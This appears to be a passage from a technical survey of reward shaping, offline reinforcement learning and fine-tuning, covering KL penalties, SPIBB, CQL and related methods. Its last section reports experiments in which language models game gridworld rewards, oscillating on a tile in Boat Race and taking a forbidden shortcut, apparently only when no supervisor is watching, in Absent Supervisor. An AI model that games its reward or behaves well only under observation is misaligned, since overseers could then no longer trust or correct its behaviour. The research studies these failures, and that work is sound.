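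Another option is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues show that after *i* rounds of such *reference resets*, the optimal policy is the same as with a single penalty of weight β/*i*. In the example of the flawed start, 20 rounds with β at 1 would raise the probability of the good action to 86 per cent, compared with 12 per cent after one round. Each round's policy stays close to the previous one, but the starting policy's flaw no longer limits the end result.

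In practice, resets did better than the formula implies. On a summarising task, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62 to 78 per cent, and no single weaker penalty did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to longer training within each round, which lets the policy settle on flatter peaks. But resets have the same weakness as restarting the baseline for a side-effect penalty. If the policy has begun to hack its reward before a reset, the hack becomes part of the new reference.

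### Removing rare bad outputs

A KL penalty can also preserve harmful behaviour that the reference policy shows only occasionally. Suppose the reference policy produces a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, that this answer scores 10 points less than the others, and that β is 2. The optimal policy still produces it about once in 15,000 attempts. Training could push the probability lower, but the KL penalty would then increase by more than the reward. At that rate, a system that answers billions of questions would give tens of thousands of dangerous answers or more.

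Even without a KL penalty, ordinary training is slow to remove rare outputs, because it directly lowers the probability only of answers that the model samples. Zhao and colleagues showed this in a small language model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

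Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers and then makes the main model less likely to give them. In the two-token test, it reduced the probability of offensive words much further than standard training did, with almost no loss of average reward. They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary and adversarial prompts, with KL penalties in the reward. Measures that reduced bad outputs generally also lowered the average of reward minus KL penalty. RePULSe gave a better trade-off, although it made only half as many updates to the main model for the same number of samples.

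The second model explores harmful behaviour so that training doesn't have to wait for the first to produce it by chance. But the second model searches for answers that the reward model scores badly, so nothing steers it towards harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.

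## What does an agent inherit when it is trained to stay close to past data?

An agent with a KL penalty still tries actions and observes their rewards, but in *offline reinforcement learning* the agent learns its policy entirely from recorded data. Engineers use it where trial and error would be dangerous and they have no simulator. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) gives the control of gas turbines as an example. The data usually come from whatever controlled the system before, and most offline methods discourage the new policy from taking actions that are rare in the data.

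### Why offline learners are pessimistic

Suppose the delivery robot's records contain 100 trips through the garden, averaging 7 points, and one lucky trip along the back lane, which earned 8 instead of the usual 1. An offline learner that picks the route with the higher average will choose the lane, and it can't discover the mistake because it collects no new data.

Actions with no records are a bigger problem, because the program still has an estimate of their value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training may select an unrecorded action just because its random starting value was high. The estimates for earlier steps then build on that value.

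The usual remedy is pessimism:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty,

where the penalty is larger for actions with fewer records. It often shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. With a penalty of 3/√*n*, the garden is worth 7 − 0.3 = 6.7 and the lane 8 − 3 = 5, so the learner chooses the garden. But if the single trip had been along the towpath with the gate open, the towpath would also have come out at 5, and the learner would have rejected a route that really is worth 8. The two sets of records look the same, so no offline method could tell a lucky trip from a typical one without further information.

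A pessimistic learner does not need good data on every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that it can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, achieves a similar effect without counting records. It trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and adds this term to the error that training tries to reduce:

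α × (average estimate for actions the policy favours − average estimate for recorded actions).

Training therefore pushes down the estimates for actions the policy favours and pushes up those for actions in the records. The two pushes largely cancel for a favoured action that is also common in the records, but an action with a high estimate that never appears in the records gets only the downward push. A larger α makes the learner's estimates more pessimistic.

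Too much pessimism produces another kind of over-caution. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) tested several offline methods on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner. One method planned for the worst world consistent with the data. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most records, instead of going to the goal. Another method subtracted κ/√*n* from the reward. It worked very well with κ at 0.003, but behaved much like the first method at 0.004 and above, and like a learner with no pessimism at 0.002 and below.

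### Copying the old policy where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' own method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), leaves the estimates alone and restricts the policy instead. It needs to know the old policy that collected the data, and works like this:

1. It counts the records for each state-action pair, meaning each action in each state.
2. If a pair has fewer records than a set threshold, the new policy gives that action exactly the probability the old policy gave it.
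3. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

It then recalculates the values for the new policy and repeats the third step until nothing changes.

Suppose the threshold is 10, and the delivery robot occasionally meets someone with a pram at a narrow gate. The old policy pushes past 70 per cent of the time, waits 20 per cent and turns back 10 per cent. The records contain five such meetings, with three pushes, one wait and one retreat. Every push hit the pram and reduced the reward by 20 points. Since all three actions have fewer than 10 records, SPIBB makes the new policy copy the old one, so the robot still pushes past 70 per cent of the time, even though the reward counts the harm correctly.

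Collecting more data with the old policy eventually solves the problem, but it is slow and causes more collisions. After about 15 meetings, pushing past has 10 records, but its probability can move only to another well-recorded action, and there isn't one yet. Waiting reaches 10 records after about 50 meetings. The new policy then stops pushing past, but by that time the robot has hit some 35 prams.

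The rule makes sense because three results may be due to luck. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times. An ordinary offline learner improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often it learned a disastrous one. This happened even with large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which the new policy may lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it. This makes no difference in the pram example, because if no action's probability can rise, none can fall. But suppose an operator adds 12 demonstrations of waiting, and waiting has the highest estimated value.

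| Action | Old policy | Records | SPIBB | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push past | 70% | 3 | 70% | 0% |
| Wait | 20% | 13 | 20% | 100% |
| Turn back | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0% |

The variant drops the harmful action based on three records. It has no safety guarantee, but in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests it was safer than the original and performed better on average.

### What the guarantee is worth

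The original SPIBB does have a guarantee. Let *N* be the threshold, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *V* the largest possible total reward, γ the discount factor and δ an accepted chance of failure. If the old policy collected the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

new policy's value ≥ old policy's value − (4*V*/(1 − γ)) × √((2/*N*) × (log(2*SA*/δ) + *S* log 2)).

For the five-by-five grid, *S* is 25, *A* is 4, *V* is 1 and γ is 0.95. With δ at 0.05 and a threshold of 10, the formula allows a shortfall of about 181 points, although no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing the allowed shortfall to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records. Scholl and colleagues tested such guarantees and concluded that useful ones need huge amounts of data. In practice, researchers choose the threshold based on how well the method performs. Scholl and colleagues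 used 7 in one set of tests and 10 in another.

The guarantee also limits only how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, so a robot that pushes past prams as often as before still satisfies it.

Whether copying helps therefore depends on how good the old policy is. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated worlds with 50 states. When the old policy was good, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. When the old policy was poor, the ordinary learner performed better on average and was safer, and SPIBB was too conservative until it had more data.

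Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a limit on total change in each state. Changes to poorly recorded actions count more towards the limit, so the probability of an action with 12 records can change twice as much as that of an action with 3 while using the same share of it. This would let the robot reduce its pushing a little after three collisions. They presented the method as provably safe under an assumption about how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption fails in some worlds for any discount factor. For example, if one state leads at random to many others, each of those has far fewer records than the state before it. They proved a guarantee for a stricter version, but the best performer in their tests was again an unproven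 variant, which doesn't count reductions in the probability of an uncertain action towards the limit.

Most of this theory covers environments small enough for a program to list every state. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to agents that use neural networks and keep collecting data. Each update must stay close to the current policy rather than a fixed old one.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

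SPIBB can preserve a harmful habit even when the reward is right. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to data can also keep an agent behaving well when it is trained on the wrong reward. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods and measured each agent's performance by the true reward.

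Fifteen of the datasets record simulated robots learning to move. The hopper, for instance, has one leg and must travel forward without falling over. The table gives results for Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), a method with provable pessimism. A score of 0 is roughly the level of random movement and 100 that of an expert. "Imitation" is a policy that copies the recorded actions.

| Robot and source of data | Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
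| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, untrained agent | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, mixed training history | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained agent and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true one. The reversed reward penalised the hopper for moving forward and for staying upright, yet the agent trained on it stayed up for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps. The agent in the data had stayed up for 457 steps, and the one trained on the true reward stayed up for 808.

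The effect also appeared in robot-arm tasks. An arm trained by imitation inserted a peg in 58 per cent of attempts. An arm trained with ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent with the true reward and 92 per cent with the reversed one.

Two features of the experiments make the results look somewhat stronger than they are. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, using true performance, so the true reward influenced even the agents trained on wrong ones. They also edited the data with wrong rewards, deleting the moments when the hopper fell. This doesn't explain the result in the first row, though, because an agent trained on the true reward with the same moments deleted scored 88.

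The results also depended on the method. When CQL was trained on data from a partly trained two-legged walker, it scored 81 with the true reward but only 2, 1 and 15 with the zero, random and reversed rewards.

### A hidden constraint

Li and colleagues explain the results by a combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

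maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions.

Training an agent to stay close to past data implicitly creates a constrained Markov decision process in which the cost is unfamiliarity. The agent's resulting tendency to remain within the data is called a *survival instinct*.

Pessimism can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose the hopper loses 1 point for every step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. Staying up for ever then gives a discounted total of −100. Suppose also that pessimism values any unrecorded situation at −200. With the falls deleted from the data, a fall leads to an unrecorded situation, so falling at once gives −200 and falling later gives a total between −200 and −100. Hopping for ever therefore has the highest value.

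Simple imitation copies recorded actions one at a time, including those that lead to a fall several steps later. The pessimistic learner avoids those actions because it considers whether they lead to situations the records don't cover.

Staying close to the data helps only if the data favour good behaviour. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so the long ones mostly show good behaviour. In the recordings from the partly trained agent, score is almost proportional to length. In the peg task, successful recordings end at the goal, which the learner treats as a place where it can stay indefinitely. Failed attempts are cut off after 500 steps. Expert data are biased in a different way, because an agent can stay close to them only by acting like an expert.

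Half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly. When the data mix partly trained and expert runs, an agent can therefore run well or badly and still stay within the data, and the wrong rewards halved its score. The hopper's mixed training history also includes many ways to stay upright without moving well. Varied data, which usually help a learner find better behaviour, therefore make it more dependent on a correct reward.

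Li and colleagues conclude that an offline learner can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are biased towards good behaviour. The claim about correct rewards assumes that the data include the best policy's actions.

### When the data favour harm

Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour if the data are biased against what the user wants. They add that an offline learner can pick up social biases, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove them. This warning follows from their theory, but they didn't train agents on data chosen to favour harm.

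Suppose the delivery robot's records contain only garden trips, and the operator corrects the reward to account for the flower beds. The value of a garden trip falls from 7 to 2, but a sufficiently pessimistic learner still chooses the garden because it rates every unrecorded route below 2. If the records also contained plenty of road trips, worth 4 each, the robot would switch to the road under the corrected reward.

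Later researchers have mostly tried to keep the effect out of their experiments. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets from which agents trained with random or constant rewards can't learn the task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also trains an agent on zero rewards for every task, and notes that learners given only expert data largely ignore the reward. On most of its tasks, agents with the true reward did best and agents with zero rewards did worst, so the first row of the hopper results isn't typical of all data.

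Li and colleagues suggest a similar check for measuring how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward).

On a scale where 100 is the best possible score, the hopper data in the first row are at about 12 and the mixed half-cheetah data are at 1.7. The check requires someone to measure hidden performance.

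Designers can also use the hidden constraint deliberately, by deleting harmful behaviour from the data before training. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 navigation datasets from Safety-Gymnasium, removing every step that incurred a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest with the true reward. ATAC met the cost limit on 9 of the 16, while the best specialised safety method for each dataset, trained on the full data, met it on 7. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

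The same deletion would backfire with SPIBB. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that are missing from the data, but SPIBB falls back on the old policy for them. If the operator removed the three collisions with prams, the data would have no records of pushing past, and the new policy would copy the old policy's 70 per cent chance of doing so. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers who don't know the old policy can estimate it from the data. If they estimated it after deleting the collisions, the estimated policy would never push past, and neither would the new one.

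## Does cautious early training make later learning safer?

An offline learner that wrongly rejected the towpath could discover its mistake only from new trips, so engineers often train in two stages. They first train a cautious policy on recorded data, then let the agent act and learn from the results. The first stage should prevent the most dangerous early mistakes, and the second should correct any wrong conclusions the agent drew from the records. But many agents get worse as soon as the second stage begins, and some never recover.

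### Why a good policy falls apart

Suppose the delivery robot's records contain only road trips, which earn 4 points each. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, has lowered both routes' estimates too far, to −2 for the road and −5 for the back lane. The road still has the higher estimate, so the robot starts there. Then it tries the lane once and earns the usual 1 point, which raises the lane's estimate to 1. The robot switches to the lane, even though the road earns 4 points, and goes back only when something raises the road's estimate.

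Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this kind of "unlearning" in a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object. The CQL agent's success rate fell when it began to act, and recovered over the same period in which its value estimates rose to a realistic level. They split the agent's regret in each round into two parts:

regret = (best possible value − estimated value) + (estimated value − value the policy really achieves).

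Pessimism keeps the second part small because the estimates rarely exceed the truth, but very low estimates make the first part large.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), gives the estimates a floor, which is usually the value of the policy that collected the data. Like CQL, Cal-QL pushes down the estimates for actions the new policy favours, but it stops pushing once an estimate reaches the floor. The robot's estimate for the road would therefore stay near 4, and a lane trip that earned 1 would no longer look like an improvement.

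On 11 simulated tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 in the second stage, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Cal-QL's average regret was 0.22 and CQL's was 0.41, where 1 is the worst possible. The floor mattered most when the records showed little variety. In a maze where every recorded run went from the same start to the same goal, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With varied records, the two methods did equally well because CQL's estimates were already realistic.

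### The downward spiral

Nakamoto and colleagues' agents kept training on the old records alongside their new experience. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, removed the records at the start of the second stage. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL recovered from its initial drop but hardly improved on its starting level.

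The explanation lies in how the agent updates its estimates. After each step, it moves the estimate for its action towards

reward now + γ × estimate for the next action,

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent turns into a street that isn't in the records, and pessimism has set the estimate there at −20. With γ at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the estimate for the turn moves towards −19.8, and the one for the step before it towards −19.6. If the agent is still training with CQL or Cal-QL, the pessimistic term also keeps lowering the estimates for actions it hasn't tried. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost what it learned in the first stage.

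Keeping the records prevents the spiral but slows later learning. On three tasks, agents that started from scratch using an ordinary online method, with the records in memory, outperformed Cal-QL agents that had the records and a first stage of training.

Zhou and colleagues address this with a warm-up, in which the agent acts for 5,000 steps with its old policy frozen to collect realistic data on the situations that policy leads to. The agent then switches to an ordinary online method, without pessimism or old records. When they kept Cal-QL for the second stage after an identical warm-up, the agent learned much more slowly, so pessimism can hold back learning even without the old records.

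They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit a block's pegs into matching holes. After the first stage, the arm succeeded from 13 of 20 starting positions. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded from all 20. A rival method that used the same records but skipped the first stage succeeded from none after 50 minutes. This was only one task, but the difference is large.

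### Steadying the start without blocking improvement

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying old data steadied the start of later training, while keeping CQL's pessimism limited later improvement. It varied the two separately on four simulated tasks. Among agents without the old data, those that dropped the pessimism in the second stage ended up performing as well as those that kept it, or better, on every task. Among agents that kept the pessimism, removing the old data often caused a sharp early drop in performance.

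The ANCHOR method replaces the old records with a temporary KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the one from the first stage. The penalty shrinks steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 of 400,000 steps. ANCHOR also removes most or all of CQL's pessimism. The table gives average success rates on six tasks, with no old records in the second stage. The early drop is the largest fall within the first 100,000 steps.

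| Method | Success before | Success after | Early drop (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 41.3% | 61.7% | 38.5 |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 69.2% | 34.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' warm-up method | 45.0% | 84.2% | 36.7 |
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 95.7% | 11.7 |

Cho and colleagues chose ANCHOR's settings for each task from 18 combinations and mostly used published settings for the other methods, so the comparison in the table probably favours ANCHOR somewhat. They conclude that a warm-up doesn't reliably prevent an early collapse. They disagree with Zhou and colleagues less than it seems, since Zhou and colleagues also saw an initial drop and claimed only that their agents recovered from it quickly. Even with a quick recovery, a robot on a real street could do damage during the drop.

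A permanent KL penalty also reduced the early drop, but it could leave the agent with a worse final policy. Cho and colleagues' theoretical bound on regret explains why, since part of the regret from staying close to the old policy is the time spent there multiplied by how far that policy falls short of the best one. The restriction should therefore be shorter when the starting policy is weak, and there is also less performance to protect. When the first stage had produced a policy that almost never succeeded, the penalty brought little benefit.

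Old records don't always prevent a drop in performance either. De Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, gave their agents both a 5,000-step warm-up and the old records, then switched them to an ordinary online method. Cal-QL agents still got worse at first on three of four tasks. In another test, they increased the recorded data until it was enough to learn an optimal policy, but online training still quickly undid what the agents had learned.

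De Lara and Shkurti suggest that the two stages lead to different kinds of network. They tested networks whose parameters lay on a straight line between an agent's network before the second stage and its network after. Where an agent's performance had dropped early on, the networks in between also performed badly, as if training had to pass through poor networks to get from one good network to another. Training needn't follow a straight line, so this evidence is only suggestive.

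Their method, SMAC, changes the first stage by training the value estimates to slope towards actions that are common in successful records, as they eventually would under an ordinary online method. On all six tasks, SMAC agents switched to either of two online methods without a drop in performance. On four of them, regret was 34 to 58 per cent lower than with the best alternative. An online method that also rewards copying recorded actions steadied some of the other agents, but they ended up with worse policies.

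Another approach is to keep the old policy available. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, freeze a policy that copies human demonstrations and train a new one alongside it. At each step, the robot takes whichever policy's action has the higher estimated value. Real robots improved their success rates by up to 3.75 times in one to two hours of practice. The method also penalises the new policy for deviating from the old one, which makes the robot's movements safer and smoother but can occasionally prevent a perfect success rate.

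### Caution under a cost limit

Early caution can also stop an agent from taking risks that its safety limit allows. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained agents offline to respect a cost limit and then let them continue learning online. On one simulated task with a limit of 20, the agent trained this way did worse than one that started from scratch. Its cost stayed far below the limit for a long time, while its reward stayed low.

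They give two reasons. The first is that most recorded actions had zero cost and offline training had raised the cost estimates of unfamiliar ones, so only familiar behaviour looked safe. The second concerns the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily each unit of cost is penalised. Offline training doesn't provide a starting value that suits the policy, and the usual update takes a long time to find one.

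Chen and colleagues' solution is to recalculate the old policy's reward and cost estimates from the records without the pessimism, then use a controller that adjusts λ faster. On the same task, the agent found a much better policy within a few updates and stayed within the limit. The recalculated estimates tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. The researchers welcome this optimism because it encourages exploration, but an agent that underestimates costs may exceed its limit while it learns.

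### When the later reward is wrong

In all these experiments, the second stage rewarded what the designers wanted, so early caution did harm by blocking improvement. The problem is different when the reward is flawed. Suppose the robot has learned only from road trips and now starts learning online with a score that ignores flower beds. Its caution kept it on the road, but it learned nothing about the garden. Once it explores, it finds a route through the garden that earns 7 points instead of 4. A fading KL penalty or more realistic value estimates would only make it find that route sooner.

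Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested whether early caution protects a language model against a flawed reward, and report that it instead makes the model more vulnerable. Their first stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

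DPO needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that a policy implies for each answer *a*. This reward is β × log(*p*(*a*)/ref(*a*)) plus a term shared by every answer to the question. DPO assumes that the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward, so the shared term cancels. Training adjusts the policy until its implied rewards fit people's choices.

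A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Suppose people prefer one answer to another nine times out of ten. Training that fits this rate exactly multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 1,200 when β is 0.31, by 9 when β is 1, and by 2.5 when β is 2.379. Sahoo and colleagues used these three values of β.

They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, at each value of β on a public dataset of answer comparisons, then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three smaller reward models, and they used accuracy on the problems as a proxy for hidden performance. To measure reward hacking, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

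| β in the first stage | Damage from reward hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most cautious model suffered 4.7 times as much damage as the least cautious one. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes a model's answers less varied, that these answers fall where the reward models disagree, and that online training then exploits the disagreement.

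Their measurements give this explanation little support. Disagreement rose with β, but entropy, which measures the variety of the models' word choices, was almost the same at all three levels (0.81 to 0.82). In the most cautious model, it rose slightly during online training. That model's answers were also a little closer to the reward models' training data, where the scores should be more reliable. The paper's proof implies that entropy rises with β, although they conclude the opposite from it.

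The DPO formula suggests a simpler explanation, which the paper doesn't test. Suppose the later reward models overrate some trick that people rejected nine times out of ten in the first stage. The first stage cuts the trick's odds about 1,200-fold with β at 0.31, so the model would rarely produce it online, but only 2.5-fold with β at 2.379, which would give online training many more chances to reinforce it. If people had liked the trick, though, the less cautious model, with β at 0.31, would produce it more often and be more likely to have it reinforced.

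### How strong the evidence is

Sahoo and colleagues report only one online run for each of three values of β. They emphasise a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, but three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so their claim of statistical significance doesn't hold. They also fitted a curve to the results and used it to mark values of β below about 1.08 as safe. As they acknowledge, the curve was bound to pass through all three points because it has three adjustable parameters.

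The damage measure is a bigger problem. The difference between relative reward and relative accuracy was mostly negative, and the measure ignores negative values. In the least cautious run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The most likely cause is that this run's first accuracy check found no correct answers, so later accuracy was divided by almost zero. Any correct answer at a later check would then have reduced the measured damage at that check to zero, however much the reward had risen. This may explain the lowest damage score in the table.

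The online stage also had its own penalty for moving away from the first-stage policy, and this penalty was stronger at higher β. The most cautious model therefore also had the tightest restriction in the online stage, so the results can't separate the effect of early caution from the effect of the later restriction.

A stronger test would vary the two penalties separately, with several runs for each combination. The paper itself recommends at least three runs per level and five to eight levels of β. With five levels, damage would increase at every step by chance only one time in 120. The test should also report plain accuracy alongside the reward, and measure accuracy on problems not used in training, since Sahoo and colleagues drew their training problems from GSM8K's test set. If damage still rose with β while the second-stage penalty stayed fixed, early caution would be the likely cause.

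## What happens when the early habit is a way of gaming the reward?

The flawed reward in Sahoo and colleagues' second stage could only strengthen tricks that the model already used from time to time. Çağatan and Zhao studied how such a trick takes over, using puzzles simple enough that observed reward and hidden performance can be compared exactly. The puzzles come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced them for ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Çağatan and Zhao turned them into text and trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of them. At each step, the model receives the grid as rows of characters, writes out its reasoning, and moves up, down, left or right. The prompt includes neither the goal nor the rewards.

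### Two puzzles and a training method

In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to do laps of a ring of eight squares, which has an arrow tile in the middle of each side. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A hidden performance score rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for any other move.

In Absent Supervisor, reaching the goal adds 50 points and each move subtracts 1. The shortcut over the 30-point penalty tile takes three moves, and the safe detour takes nine. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. When there is no supervisor, the penalty lowers the agent's hidden performance score but not its reward.

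Çağatan and Zhao trained the models with GRPO, using groups of four attempts from the same starting position. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO usually divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### What the models learned

Models of all four sizes learned to step on and off a single arrow tile in Boat Race and to use the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. In Absent Supervisor, observed reward rose sharply for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while their hidden performance ended near zero. The table gives approximate scores for the larger models.

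| Model and puzzle | Observed before | Observed after | Hidden before | Hidden after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion, Boat Race | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| 14 billion, Boat Race | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |
| 7 billion, Absent Supervisor | −50 | 25 | −56 | 10 |
| 14 billion, Absent Supervisor | −63 | 40 | −63 | 25 |

The Absent Supervisor figures for the 7-billion-parameter model cover only two of the three runs, because the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget for training the 14-billion-parameter model on these two puzzles, so they stopped after just over 100 steps, before its behaviour had settled.

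They emphasise the gap between observed reward and hidden performance, which appeared only with training. But hidden performance also rose by more than 20 points in every row. The untrained models mostly wandered about until time ran out, so even a model that gamed the reward did better. The models locked into behaviour that was better than where they started but much worse than what the designers wanted.

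### Would the wanted behaviour have earned more?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the habit to a failure to explore. They say a language model reads the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the safe alternative. This can be the whole explanation only if the safe alternative earns more observed reward once the model tries it. Readers can check this against the reward rules in Leike and colleagues' paper and in DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*.

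In Boat Race, perfect laps and perfect stepping back and forth both earn the maximum reward. Arrow tiles are never next to each other, so an agent can enter one at most every second move. In a 50-step episode, that allows 25 entries worth 3 points each, minus 1 point per step, for a total of 75 − 50 = 25 points. The rewards also come in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1, so they don't distinguish laps from stepping back and forth. The maximum observed reward of about 50 that Çağatan and Zhao report is for the original 100-step episodes.

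More exploration at the start might have led some runs to settle on laps by chance, but laps would not have earned more reward, so the fault is in the reward itself.

Absent Supervisor contains both kinds of error:

| Behaviour | Observed, supervisor present | Observed, supervisor absent | Average observed | Average hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the shortcut | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
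| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

When the supervisor is present, the detour earns 24 points more than the shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut anyway has an estimation error that exploration can correct. Suppose one of four attempts takes the detour. The group's average is 23, so the detour gets an advantage of +18 and each shortcut gets −6. When the supervisor is absent, the same split gives an average of 45.5, and the detour gets −4.5. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns the detour's +18 and −4.5 into +1.7 and −1.7. It therefore discourages the detour in unsupervised episodes as strongly as it encourages it in supervised ones, even though the detour gains 24 points when the supervisor is present and loses only 6 when the supervisor is absent.

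The results for the 14-billion-parameter model suggest that it did explore. A model that always took the shortcut would average at most 32 on observed reward and 17 on hidden performance. This one reached about 40 and 25, so it must often have taken the detour when the supervisor was present. The scores indicate that it had largely learned to behave well only while supervised, which is the behaviour Leike and colleagues built the puzzle to detect. Çağatan and Zhao instead describe the model as locking into the shortcut before it found this safer policy. Better exploration had improved hidden performance, but a model that maximises observed reward can't get above 29. Gaining the remaining 12 points of hidden performance would lower its observed reward by 3 points on average.

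The 7-billion-parameter model's scores of 25 and 10 are consistent with it usually taking the shortcut in both cases, with some failed attempts. Lack of exploration explains part of this model's shortfall.

Leike and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against the idea that a language model's early competence is to blame. They trained two ordinary agents that started with no knowledge of grids or goals. One of them, Rainbow, began by moving entirely at random, and its share of random moves fell to 1 per cent over 900,000 steps. Both agents still learned to use the shortcut when the supervisor was absent and to go back and forth in Boat Race. Leike and colleagues explain that an agent has an incentive to overcome a weakness that lowers its reward, but no incentive to correct a fault in the reward itself.

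Çağatan and Zhao also trained models on a grid where the agent has to get past lava that may shift between training and testing. The reward there is correct, and training improved both observed reward and test results at every model size.

### Why the attempted fixes failed

Çağatan and Zhao first tried finer credit assignment. GRPO gives a whole attempt one score, so a good move in a bad attempt is penalised as much as the rest. A variant called GiGPO also compares different moves made from the same square. GiGPO made no difference in Absent Supervisor. If every attempt takes the shortcut, GiGPO has no other move to compare it with, and in an unsupervised episode an accurate comparison would still rate the shortcut higher.

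The prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao also lengthened the history that the model sees from 2 steps to 10, hoping that it would detect repetitive behaviour. But they report this test for Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut takes only three moves, so there is little repetition to detect. Detecting repetition may also not be enough to stop it. When they gave Boat Race to GPT-5-mini without training it, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued to do so.

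The last fix tried was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for making the choice of tokens more random. With a weight of 0.01, the models learned the same habits as before. With a weight of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards swung between large negative values.

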